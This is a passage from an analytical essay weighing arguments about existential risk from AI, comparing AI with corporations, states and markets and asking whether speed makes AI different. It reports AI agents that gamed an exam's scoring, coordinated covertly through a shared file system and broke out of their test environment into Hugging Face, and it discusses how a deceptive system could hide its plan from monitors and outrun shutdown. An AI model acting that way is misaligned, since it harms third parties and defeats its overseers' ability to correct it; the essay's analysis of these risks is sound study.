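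The two groups' estimates moved slightly closer together, but argument may not have been the reason. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could also summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood each other.

At the start, the worried group's median corresponded to odds of 1 to 3 and the sceptics' to odds of 1 to 999. The median sceptic would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach the worried group's median. The researchers asked both groups to look for such evidence that might appear soon. They wanted questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100.

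One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the other group less worried if it was no. Yet the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, averaged over both possible answers. They illustrate how informative their better questions were with a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% after one answer or 0.41% after the other. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 would produce the rise to 3.37%. It would take nearly five independent pieces of evidence that strong to reach a ratio of 333.

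The groups also wanted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence that AI systems were actually seeking power or that lethal technologies were being developed. The worried participants cared more about progress in alignment research. Evidence that would settle the matter for one group might therefore not change the other's view.

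The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The worried participants started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. According to Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), the disagreement was partly about the burden of proof. In effect, both groups accepted Sagan's slogan but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would end a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, while the others thought it was the claim that humans would go on living safely beside something much cleverer than themselves.

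The sceptics were more worried than the 0.12% figure suggests. Many found their own forecasts worryingly high, and one said their side would consider even a 1% risk high. They also thought very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including misery and a large fall in population as well as extinction, were almost as likely as the other group did.

The researchers chose participants for their disagreement, so the medians are not estimates of what experts in general believe. The study is also dated. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, researchers in September 2025 revisited forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament, held in 2022, and found that superforecasters and specialists had both badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to test results that AI then achieved.

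This should make anyone doubt more strongly that AI will change the world slowly, and doubt dates like 2450. It is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Both groups in the 2023 study already expected very powerful AI by 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI abilities would not change either group's mind. The attack on Hugging Face is closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted, although it falls short of an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown.

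### Whose starting point is the default?

In December 2025 Thorstad accused some of his opponents of using arithmetic to try to get around the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The dispute was about the time of perils hypothesis, which is broader than AI risk. It holds that existential risk from all sources is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, often rely on this hypothesis because if the risk stayed high forever, humanity would probably not last long enough to have a vast future worth protecting.

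Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for it. He says his opponents often contest neither point, and answer instead that the hypothesis surely deserves some "nontrivial" probability, perhaps 1%, and that 1% is enough because so much would be at stake. He calls this the nontrivial probability gambit, and objects that it substitutes the 1% for an argument.

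Thorstad argues that a high-stakes hypothesis shouldn't get even a 1% probability without argument, mainly because anybody can invent one. His example is that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. No more than 100 incompatible stories about the future can each have a probability of 1%, and people could easily invent more than that, so most must be far less probable. The time of perils hypothesis requires that risk is very high now, falls within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth of that level or less, and stays there for a million years or more. Thorstad holds that such a claim has a trivial probability by default, and that anyone who wants to assign a higher one must argue for it. Relying on several such assumptions lowers the probability further, since three independent assumptions at 1% each have a joint probability of one in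 a million.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticised, replied that Thorstad had misread him and that the 1% figure was only an illustration. His point was that someone weighing up expected benefits can't dismiss a hypothesis just because it is "inconclusive" or probably false. People insure against house fires, for example, even though fires are improbable. Chappell argued that to dismiss the hypothesis, Thorstad would have to show that its probability is negligible.

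Chappell also rejects the idea that low probabilities are the default here. He finds some of Thorstad's assumptions extremely implausible, such as his apparent confidence that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years. Chappell argues that neither of them may treat his own priors as correct until the other makes an extensive case against them, and that whoever wants to change someone else's mind has to offer a reason.

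Thorstad is right that stating a probability does not give a reason to believe it, and that long, specific stories start with low probabilities. But his carols example is a poor comparison, because nobody wants that future, whereas most people want to be safe and will work for it. That gives some reason to think risk could fall. "Implausible to begin with" is also a judgement about probability, so Chappell can fairly ask where it came from.

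Thorstad counts the claim that AI poses a significant near-term existential risk among those he considers implausible and poorly supported. His argument from specificity is weaker here. AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, so the broad claim does not depend on any one detailed story being true. There is also no neutral way to count possible futures and work out what share of them end badly. A sceptic who gives a low probability therefore needs an argument too, and the usual one is humanity's record of living with powerful things it does not fully control.

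## The comparison with corporations, states and markets

Humanity has lived with corporations, states and markets for centuries, and sceptics can turn that record into an argument with five steps:

1. Powerful systems with partly bad goals already exist.
2. The premises of the basic argument for existential risk from AI fit those systems.
3. Those systems have not ended humanity or permanently taken control of its future.
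4. So the premises of the basic argument do not make a catastrophe likely, unless AI also has a relevant difference.
5. So proponents must say what that difference is.

Few people would dispute that such systems exist. *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes nation-states and corporations as entities that outthink the cleverest individuals, could live forever and have enslaved and murdered millions of people. The other steps in the argument need more defence.

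### Replacing "AI" with "corporation"

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to something else, leads to a plainly false conclusion. Grace tests the basic argument this way by applying it to corporations. In this version, corporations are likely to be goal-directed because that makes money, and their goals will probably be bad because nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. Corporations will then ruin the future, because they are far more intelligent than a person and so can gain power more easily.

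A few parts of the argument do not carry over to corporations, such as the claim that machine learning might produce goals by accident, but Grace thinks the argument can do without them. She agrees that the corporate version points to real problems, since corporations seek power and their goals are not humanity's. But the goals overlap enough that many people are glad corporations exist, other organised groups can more or less keep the problems under control, and hardly anyone expects a corporation to kill everyone.

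Grace mentions three possible reasons for this. Corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. They may not be smart enough to destroy the world. Or they may not pursue one goal consistently enough to do so. Any of these might rescue the argument about AI, but proponents would have to add it to their premises and defend the revised claim. For example, "superhuman systems with bad goals will ruin the future" might become "superhuman systems with bad goals and no people inside them will ruin the future".

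Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

### How intelligent is a corporation?

Proponents can reply that the basic argument does not fit corporations, because corporations are not superhuman in the way that matters. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* makes this case from Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the debate. A corporation is much better than any individual at work that people can divide among themselves. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in 2010, when the best Go players were still human, a company the size of Microsoft would probably have lost a match against the world champion, because the other employees could not have added much to the play of the strongest player on its staff. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game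 against a team that anyone in the world could join.

Asking more people for ideas does little to improve the best one. Suppose the quality of people's ideas for a strategy follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a company asks 10 people for an idea and uses the best one, it can expect a score of about 123. With 1,000 people it can expect about 149, so a hundred times as many people add only 26 points. The gain would be smaller if managers couldn't always tell which idea was best.

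Arbital holds that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft. Corporations often seem to be worse strategists than their own chief executives, and outsiders can often see better ways to achieve a corporation's goals. A superintelligence could have one enormous mind instead of many small ones that have to talk to each other. It could also use tactics that no human has imagined, and make copies of itself that cooperate perfectly.

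Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks like a person but much faster, collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds, and quality superintelligence thinks better thoughts. According to AISafety.info, corporations come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserves even that term for groups far more capable than any that exist. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone at the same time, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's general relativity.

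Einstein relied on geometry that other people had worked out decades earlier, so his example is less clear than it looks. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from this kind of sharing. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's power comes almost entirely from other people's intelligence. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century. So we should not expect an AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann to invent better weapons than a whole society can. It would also need money, allies and legal rights, which people might refuse to give it. However, Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing what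 humanity knows and at coordinating with each other.

Which side is right depends on how capable the AI systems are and how many there are. Grace uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human. One such system is less formidable than Boeing, so her comparison with corporations works there. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" in a much stronger sense, which no corporation meets. Grace thinks AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems together as capable as a million of today's civilisations probably could. A proponent who names intelligence as the relevant difference therefore has to give reasons to expect either AI far more capable than the best human or a great deal of AI.

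Arbital also points out that corporations are much less single-minded than a maximiser. Their executives worry about going to prison, and their employees do not all pursue the same goals. If a corporation had a rival's chief executive assassinated, most of the profit would go to people other than those who took the risk. This is true, but Arbital compares corporations with an AI that wants to kill everyone and turn everything into paperclips. Sceptics agree that such an AI would be worse than a corporation, but doubt that developers will build anything like it.

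### Do markets and AI models have goals at all?

Markets fit the basic argument less well than corporations do, since they have no board and no plans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) compares AI models to markets and bureaucracies on the grounds that none of these is an intelligent agent. A price summarizes a huge amount of information about what people want and what goods cost to make. A bureaucracy summarizes a population in categories and statistics, and a large AI model does something similar with what people have written. Each summary leaves things out, sometimes with terrible results. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few variables and paid little attention to the trouble building in housing. People often talk about markets and states as if they had minds, and Farrell and colleagues think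 we make the same mistake with chatbots.

Farrell and Shalizi repeat in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that markets, bureaucracies and present AI all lack intentions, although they admit that the older systems are often indifferent to people and sometimes harmful to them. If AI systems have no goals, the basic argument fails at its first premise and sceptics do not need the comparison. If markets have no goals either, they show that powerful systems can harm people without meaning to, but they are little evidence that people can survive systems that do have goals.

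The description also fits the chatbots of early 2025 better than it fits current AI agents. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system might one day act on the world and form its own goals, but thought all such systems were still very far from human abilities. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test. A model can be a summary of human writing and also choose what an agent does next. Sceptics therefore do better to compare AI with corporations and states, which make plans, than with markets.

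### How reassuring is the record?

Corporations are an easy case for sceptics because more powerful organisations restrain them. A government can fine a corporation, break it up or imprison its directors, and no government would let one keep nuclear weapons. States are a harder case. They organised the Holocaust and the Gulag, and several have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, but another officer might have decided differently.

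The nuclear record is also short. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of a large nuclear war were 1% a year, humanity would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one, and a 63% chance of having one over a century. An annual risk of zero would make the 77 years without such a war only about twice as likely as a 1% risk would. Surviving states for a few generations is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. This does not show that they are an existential risk, since a large nuclear war might not cause extinction or permanent collapse.

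People also worked hard for the safety they have. Farrell and colleagues mention libel laws and peer review, which limit the harm print can do, and deposit insurance and securities regulators, which do the same for markets. All of these have needed constant revision. This history suggests that people can learn to live with dangerous systems if they have time to make mistakes and correct them, but it gives no reason to think that such systems are harmless when nobody intervenes.

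People have only weak and slow control over the world economy, but they have not permanently lost it. Nobody decides what the economy does, and it goes on emitting carbon although most governments say they want less of it. One could argue from this that people lost control long ago, but governments can still tax carbon, and some do. Existing systems have not caused an existential catastrophe, though they may have come closer to causing one than sceptics suggest.

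### Who has to explain the difference?

A proponent may also ask why only proponents bear the burden of argument. AI systems resemble corporations in some ways and differ from them in others, so if proponents must show that the differences matter, perhaps sceptics should have to show that the similarities do.

If a sceptic concludes only that the basic argument is incomplete, I think they can defend the comparison without any theory of analogy, because proponents chose the similarities themselves. Proponents said that AI would be dangerous because it would be superhuman and have bad goals, and the sceptic points to other things that fit that description. Suppose someone warns us not to keep a tiger because it has claws, eats meat and hunts for fun. We can answer that this is also true of a cat. The warning is still right, and its author can easily repair it by adding that a tiger weighs 200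 kilograms. Proponents should likewise be able to name a relevant difference if AI has one.

Some sceptics go further and conclude that AI will be no more dangerous than corporations. That is a prediction of their own, so they need to show that whatever has kept corporations survivable will also work on AI. Arbital calls it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it has a precedent. It also warns against "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps repeating its favourite comparison and neither argues about which one fits.

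### What keeps existing systems in check

Risk analysts often treat risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, applies this formula to AI and asks where the vulnerability lies. In one popular scenario, AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone. Benthall replies that the immediate hazard is then the virus, which AI experts know little about and which somebody might invent a bit later anyway, and that better public health would help in either case. This is good advice, but a delay could matter because it would give people time to develop better vaccines.

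Other proponents fear that AI will dominate humanity for its own purposes. Here Benthall suggests studying how people have dominated one another, and with what success. He would also look at what an AI system would depend on, such as supplies of energy and components that people could sabotage, and at who would pay its running costs. The same approach works for corporations and states. Four things seem to have stopped them from destroying humanity or taking permanent control:

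1. They are made of people, who may refuse to take part.
2. They depend on people's labour, money and consent.
3. They face rivals of similar strength.
4. They act at roughly human speed.

The most direct check on corporations and states is that their members can refuse to carry out orders. Arbital observes that even a tobacco company consists of people who would balk at being turned into paperclips. Governments also have to be careful with their soldiers and police, because these people have consciences, families and neighbours. But refusal protects humanity as a whole much better than it protects any minority, since millions of people have obeyed orders to kill members of other groups.

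Companies and states that depend on people have a reason to serve them, even when nobody refuses to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy and that workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. A company that wants to grow therefore has to hire people and make things that people want. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper contrasts these with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, so they need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less.

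Competition between rivals is a less reliable protection. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) reconstructs Bostrom's argument as a contest among humans, governments and computers, in which any system that gets far enough ahead can dominate the world. Benthall doubts that AI would get so far ahead, partly because it would need data and hardware from its surroundings, and expects many systems to compete for resources instead. That competition would not necessarily be good for people. In *Can humanity live with a misaligned ASI?*, Matuschak considers Kevin Lacker's proposal that we could live with badly aligned superintelligences by making them compete and giving them rules such as "no violence". Matuschak sees no particular reason why the resulting balance of power should benefit us. European empires competed fiercely over Africa in the late nineteenth century, and Africans benefited little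 from it. Competition between corporations protects customers because the corporations want their customers' money, so this protection also relies on dependence.

Human speed matters because it gives everyone else time to react. A large corporation can do thousands of things at once, but people still have to meet to make its important decisions.

### A test for relevant differences

A proponent therefore has to identify a difference between AI and corporations, states and markets that meets three conditions. There must be evidence that AI has the distinguishing feature or will have it. The difference must disable at least one of the checks listed above. It must also be large enough for the failure of that check to make an existential catastrophe a serious possibility.

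Many differences between AI and these institutions don't disable any of the checks that restrain the institutions. AI runs on silicon, for example, but that doesn't disable a check. An AI that could persuade anyone of anything would prevent people from restraining it by refusing to cooperate, but a proponent would need evidence that such persuasion is possible. Whether a difference is large enough to disable a check is often the hardest condition to judge. If a government replaced one police officer in ten with a machine, it would still need the other nine to obey. If it replaced all of them, refusal by the police would no longer protect anybody, although the government might still depend on its citizens' taxes.

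The same test applies to Grace's three reasons. The first, that an AI system has no people inside it, is already true, and if the system could also do without human help, people could no longer restrain it by refusing to cooperate. Much greater intelligence would leave it without equal rivals. Greater coherence would remove the half-heartedness that Arbital describes in corporations, whose executives have lives and worries of their own. But intelligence and coherence great enough to have these effects are still predictions.

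AI may also be easier to control in some ways. Developers can copy a model and study the copy, or run it a thousand times in a simulation to see when it misbehaves, which nobody can do with a corporation. This is no guarantee, because a clever enough system might recognise a simulation and behave well in it. Still, those who argue that AI poses an existential risk should count the new checks that are possible with AI as well as the existing ones that would no longer work.

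### Complexity as a source of danger

Society is a complex adaptive system. Its parts adjust to shocks, which sceptics tend to find reassuring, but systems with many connected parts can also fail suddenly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses the possibility of sudden failure to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without superintelligence.

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligence causes one abrupt and overwhelming event. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She describes how a small fault could spread through a system of connected parts, with each failure overloading other parts or feeding back into the first, until the whole system changes state at some threshold. One failed power station can black out a region in this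 way, and one bad trade can set off a chain of automated ones.

She illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A society might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with. A public that no longer believes official announcements, for example, would respond badly to an epidemic.

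Kasirzadeh's scenario of collapse spreading through connected systems usefully corrects the idea that only a single all-powerful machine could be dangerous. It is less successful as an answer to the sceptic, because connected systems have failed in this way without AI. The financial crisis of 2008 spread from housing to banks to whole economies, and the world recovered. Engineers repair a blacked-out grid with equipment and people from outside it. Kasirzadeh's argument requires the collapse to be permanent, and it is not obvious why the survivors could not rebuild. AI might connect everything so closely that no outside help remains, which would be a relevant difference, but a scenario can only show that this is conceivable.

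### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues answer more directly what AI has that a corporation lacks. They accept that the economy, culture and states serve human interests fairly well, but they attribute this to all three having always needed people, and argue that AI could end that need. Corporations and states would still exist, with the same legal forms and perhaps the same names, but without the dependence on people that made them survivable.

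The process could start with ordinary competition. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and better, and companies that refuse lose to their competitors. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might do nearly all cognitive work, including any new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move to. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. The state collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from citizens, much as some governments rely on oil revenue. It can also automate its police and army, which removes the officers who might refuse an order, and use AI surveillance to stop protests before they start.

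Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful ideologies have always depended on living people to believe them and pass them on, so the most destructive ones tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, that limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another could make things worse. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, people depend on the state instead of employers, while the state no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their wealth to influence the state, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Rivalry between companies or countries, which restrains existing systems, would instead push each of them to adopt AI faster.

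All of this could happen without any AI system rebelling or having bad goals, even if each did exactly what its owner asked. The argument for gradual disempowerment therefore differs from Grace's three premises, and aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

The difference seems real, at least in prospect, since AI companies are openly trying to build systems that can do almost any cognitive job. It would also disable both refusal and dependence, but I don't think the evidence on its size is strong. Kulveit and colleagues themselves describe workers' share of American income as stable at the time they wrote. Their best historical evidence is rentier states, which show that governments give citizens less say when they need them less, but not that they let them die. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. All rentier states also employ human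 police and soldiers, so nobody has observed a state that needs no people at all.

It also matters who ends up in charge. If a few owners of AI companies controlled everything, most people would lose their influence, but humans would still decide the future. Kulveit and colleagues think power might pass to the AI systems themselves, because the systems' work would be too fast, extensive and complicated for anyone to supervise. People might remain rich for a long time while this happened. Extinction would require something further to go wrong. Kulveit and colleagues mainly suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities.

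Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides into disaster with hardly any resistance, through feedback loops that only make matters worse. But people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Likewise, people who expect AI to take their jobs might strike, vote for bans or sabotage data centres long before the jobs are gone. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

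This is a good objection to the view that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. Resistance has often changed how societies use a technology, and the reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation shows how quickly public concern about AI can grow. But Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and argue that AI would weaken their means of doing so. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer does not need the strikers. Resistance would therefore have to come early, while people still have something to withhold. Jedlička does not claim that conflict would make the transition safe, and expects that it could be very disruptive.

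Unlike a sudden takeover, the process should leave signs along the way. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, counted separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. Someone who doubts that institutions will stop needing people could agree in advance on figures that would change their mind.

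## Whether speed makes AI different

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would take years, and people could watch it happen. Many proponents instead fear that AI will act too fast for anyone to react. That would remove a protection people have with corporations and states, which act at roughly human speed.

### Three kinds of speed

People who call AI fast may mean that a system thinks fast, that its owners can copy it fast, or that it acts faster than whoever would have to correct it.

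Thinking speed is how quickly one system works through a problem. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities nobody can notice a signal and physically react in less than about a second. A computer chip designed for share trading at the time could prepare a trade in 740 nanoseconds, nearly 900,000 times faster than the grandmaster recognises checkmate. That chip did one simple task. A language model that reads a long contract in seconds and answers questions about it is closer to what we mean by thinking.

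A corporation's size does not give it this kind of speed. Its employees think as fast as the people who regulate it, and hiring 10,000 more does not make any of them think faster. Fifty lawyers can divide a contract among themselves, but one person still has to read all of it to notice that clause 4 contradicts clause 90. Corporations can buy fast computers, as banks do, but that speed comes from the machines.

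Copying makes AI different from a human workforce. Once developers have trained a model, they can run as many copies as they have chips for, and every copy starts with the same skills. A company that wants another experienced engineer has to find one or wait years while somebody learns the job. Large corporations have part of this advantage because they can do thousands of things at once, but recruiting and training take months, new employees understand their instructions differently, and managers spend more and more time coordinating everybody.

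Whether AI moves too fast to correct depends on how quickly people respond as well as on the AI. Even slow institutions can outpace correction. Companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s and doctors warned about it almost at once, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Correction took most of a century, with terrible effects on children's health, but humanity survived. A proponent who appeals to speed therefore has to explain why a failure to correct AI in time would be worse.

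### The argument from correction

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Corporations, states and markets have remained survivable partly because people notice the harm they do and correct it before it becomes irreversible.
2. AI systems could do irreversible harm faster than people can notice and correct it.
3. So this check would fail with AI.

People wrote most banking rules and libel laws after something had gone wrong, which fits the first premise. The second premise is much harder to establish because it requires the harm to be irreversible as well as quick.

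An example with invented numbers shows what the comparison depends on. Suppose an AI system is carrying out a harmful plan with 200 steps. Each step depends on the one before, so running extra copies does not help. The system takes a minute per step and works day and night. A team of people with the same plan would take two hours per step and work a 40-hour week. The company whose computers the AI or the team is using needs three and a half days to respond: a day to notice, two days to work out what is happening, and half a day to decide to shut everything down. A regulator needs six months.

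| Plan | Human team | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 steps happen on a computer | 10 weeks | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Five of the steps take two weeks each, whoever is doing them | Almost 20 weeks | 10 weeks and 3 hours |

If every step happens on a computer, the company stops the people after about 14 steps, but the AI system finishes more than three days before the company acts. The regulator acts too late to stop either the people or the AI system.

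In the second version, five steps involve waiting for something in the outside world, such as a delivery, a laboratory result or an official's signature. The AI system is still about 500 times faster at the other 195 steps, but only about twice as fast overall, and the company has weeks to spare. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If waiting takes up half the time a job needs, even an infinitely fast worker can only halve the total.

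But the company's three and a half days begin only when there is something to notice. A system that hid its plan, or whose deliveries looked like ordinary business, could wait ten weeks without alerting the company. The danger would then come mostly from deception, and a slower system that deceived as well might also succeed.

Correction can also become faster. If a monitoring program paused the plan after one minute of suspicious activity, the AI system would complete about one step. Stock exchanges already pause trading automatically in a similar way.

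### The flash crash

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the final report by the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the regulators' explanation in *The Flash Crash* (2017). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster as trading volume rose. At first other traders bought the contracts, including firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. By 2:45 buy orders had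 fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

Then, at 2:45:28, software at the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange reopened with an auction, prices steadied, and by 3:08 most were close to their levels before the fall. By then, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds had gone through at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

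The 2010 flash crash is a hard case for proponents who argue that speed makes AI different. People had lived with markets for centuries, but this failure happened at machine speed, and a simple automatic pause in trading seems to have ended it. Electronic markets are fast without being an existential risk, so speed alone is not enough to make a system one.

A proponent can reply that the brake worked because the problem was easy. Engineers had foreseen this type of failure, and the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) mention that the same software had paused E-mini trading several times before, including during the financial crisis of 2008. Every E-mini trade went through one exchange, which could stop them all. Nobody had designed the selling program to get around a pause, and it kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were already rising.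 The worst trades could also be reversed. A capable AI system with a harmful goal might anticipate the pause, act in many places at once and do damage that nobody could reverse.

The evidence that the pause caused the recovery is decent but not conclusive. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the rally, but it was assessing its own product. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, though its members warned that five seconds might be too short after a major news event. Slowing or pausing a system can also move the problem elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, and some observers told the regulators that this made matters worse by sending orders to other exchanges, though others thought it helped.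 A company that paused its own AI systems would have a similar problem if copies were already running on somebody else's computers.

People took much longer than the software to correct the market. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June the SEC approved rules that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes. The regulators published their full explanation on 30 September, nearly five months after a crash that lasted minutes. They could take that long because prices had recovered the same afternoon.

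Shorter crashes are common. Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden falls and rises in individual US shares between 2006 and 2011, each larger than 0.8% and lasting less than 1.5 seconds. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) found 526 such events in 100 heavily traded shares in 2014, and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines shares had 444 of these on one day in January 2021, during a scramble by investors who had bet against various companies. Excluding those 444, the total still nearly doubled between 2014 and 2021.

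Henrichs and colleagues point out that human staff can hardly intervene in events this short. They don't blame machines alone, because any trader who cancels orders can briefly leave a market short of buyers or sellers, and single large orders triggered 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008. Whatever the cause, thousands of these crashes have ended before anyone could react, and hardly anyone has noticed. This is good evidence that acting faster than people can respond is not enough to cause a catastrophe.

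### The attack on Hugging Face

The trading program of 2010 followed a simple rule, but the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could plan and tell one another what they had found. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was giving its agents a cybersecurity exam in what it thought was an isolated environment, and the agents communicated by using a file-sharing system as a message board.

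METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, analysed the incident and identified 1,200 agents that exchanged 70,000 messages on the board; 700 of these agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already found a way to produce the exam's answers without solving the problems as its makers intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

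One agent found a way to obtain private files, and within hours hundreds of others were using it. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents took under 13 hours to gain administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers. A criminal gang could discover the same weakness but would have trouble finding hundreds of skilled people to exploit it the same day.

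OpenAI reacted much more slowly. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

The earlier warnings make this a less clear example of AI outrunning correction than it first appears. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to agents using the message board but decided that they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had seen an agent using the board a month before that. People had two weeks to act between the alert and the peak of the attack, but they misjudged what they saw, so they might not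 have stopped slower agents either. Speed mattered more once the attack had begun, because by then a delay of one weekend was enough for the agents to get a long way in.

OpenAI has since chosen a remedy much like the stock exchange's. According to CyberScoop, its systems will alert staff to problems within 30 minutes and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves them. This is much better than a week, but an agent that takes one step a minute can still take 30 steps before staff are alerted.

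### Factories, experiments and politics

Much of what matters in the world does not happen on computers, and thinking faster does little to speed it up. Grace's example of the Manhattan Project, which took years even with John von Neumann's help, applies to speed as well as to intelligence. The project had to build enormous plants to make uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and faster thinking would not have made the concrete set sooner. Grace also imagines a world in which AI has little room to outperform people at many tasks, and science becomes extremely fast only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, which excludes medicine. She guesses that AI in fact has a lot of room to do better than people. Even so, a brilliant system would have to wait for some results, such as whether a drug prevents strokes over five years.

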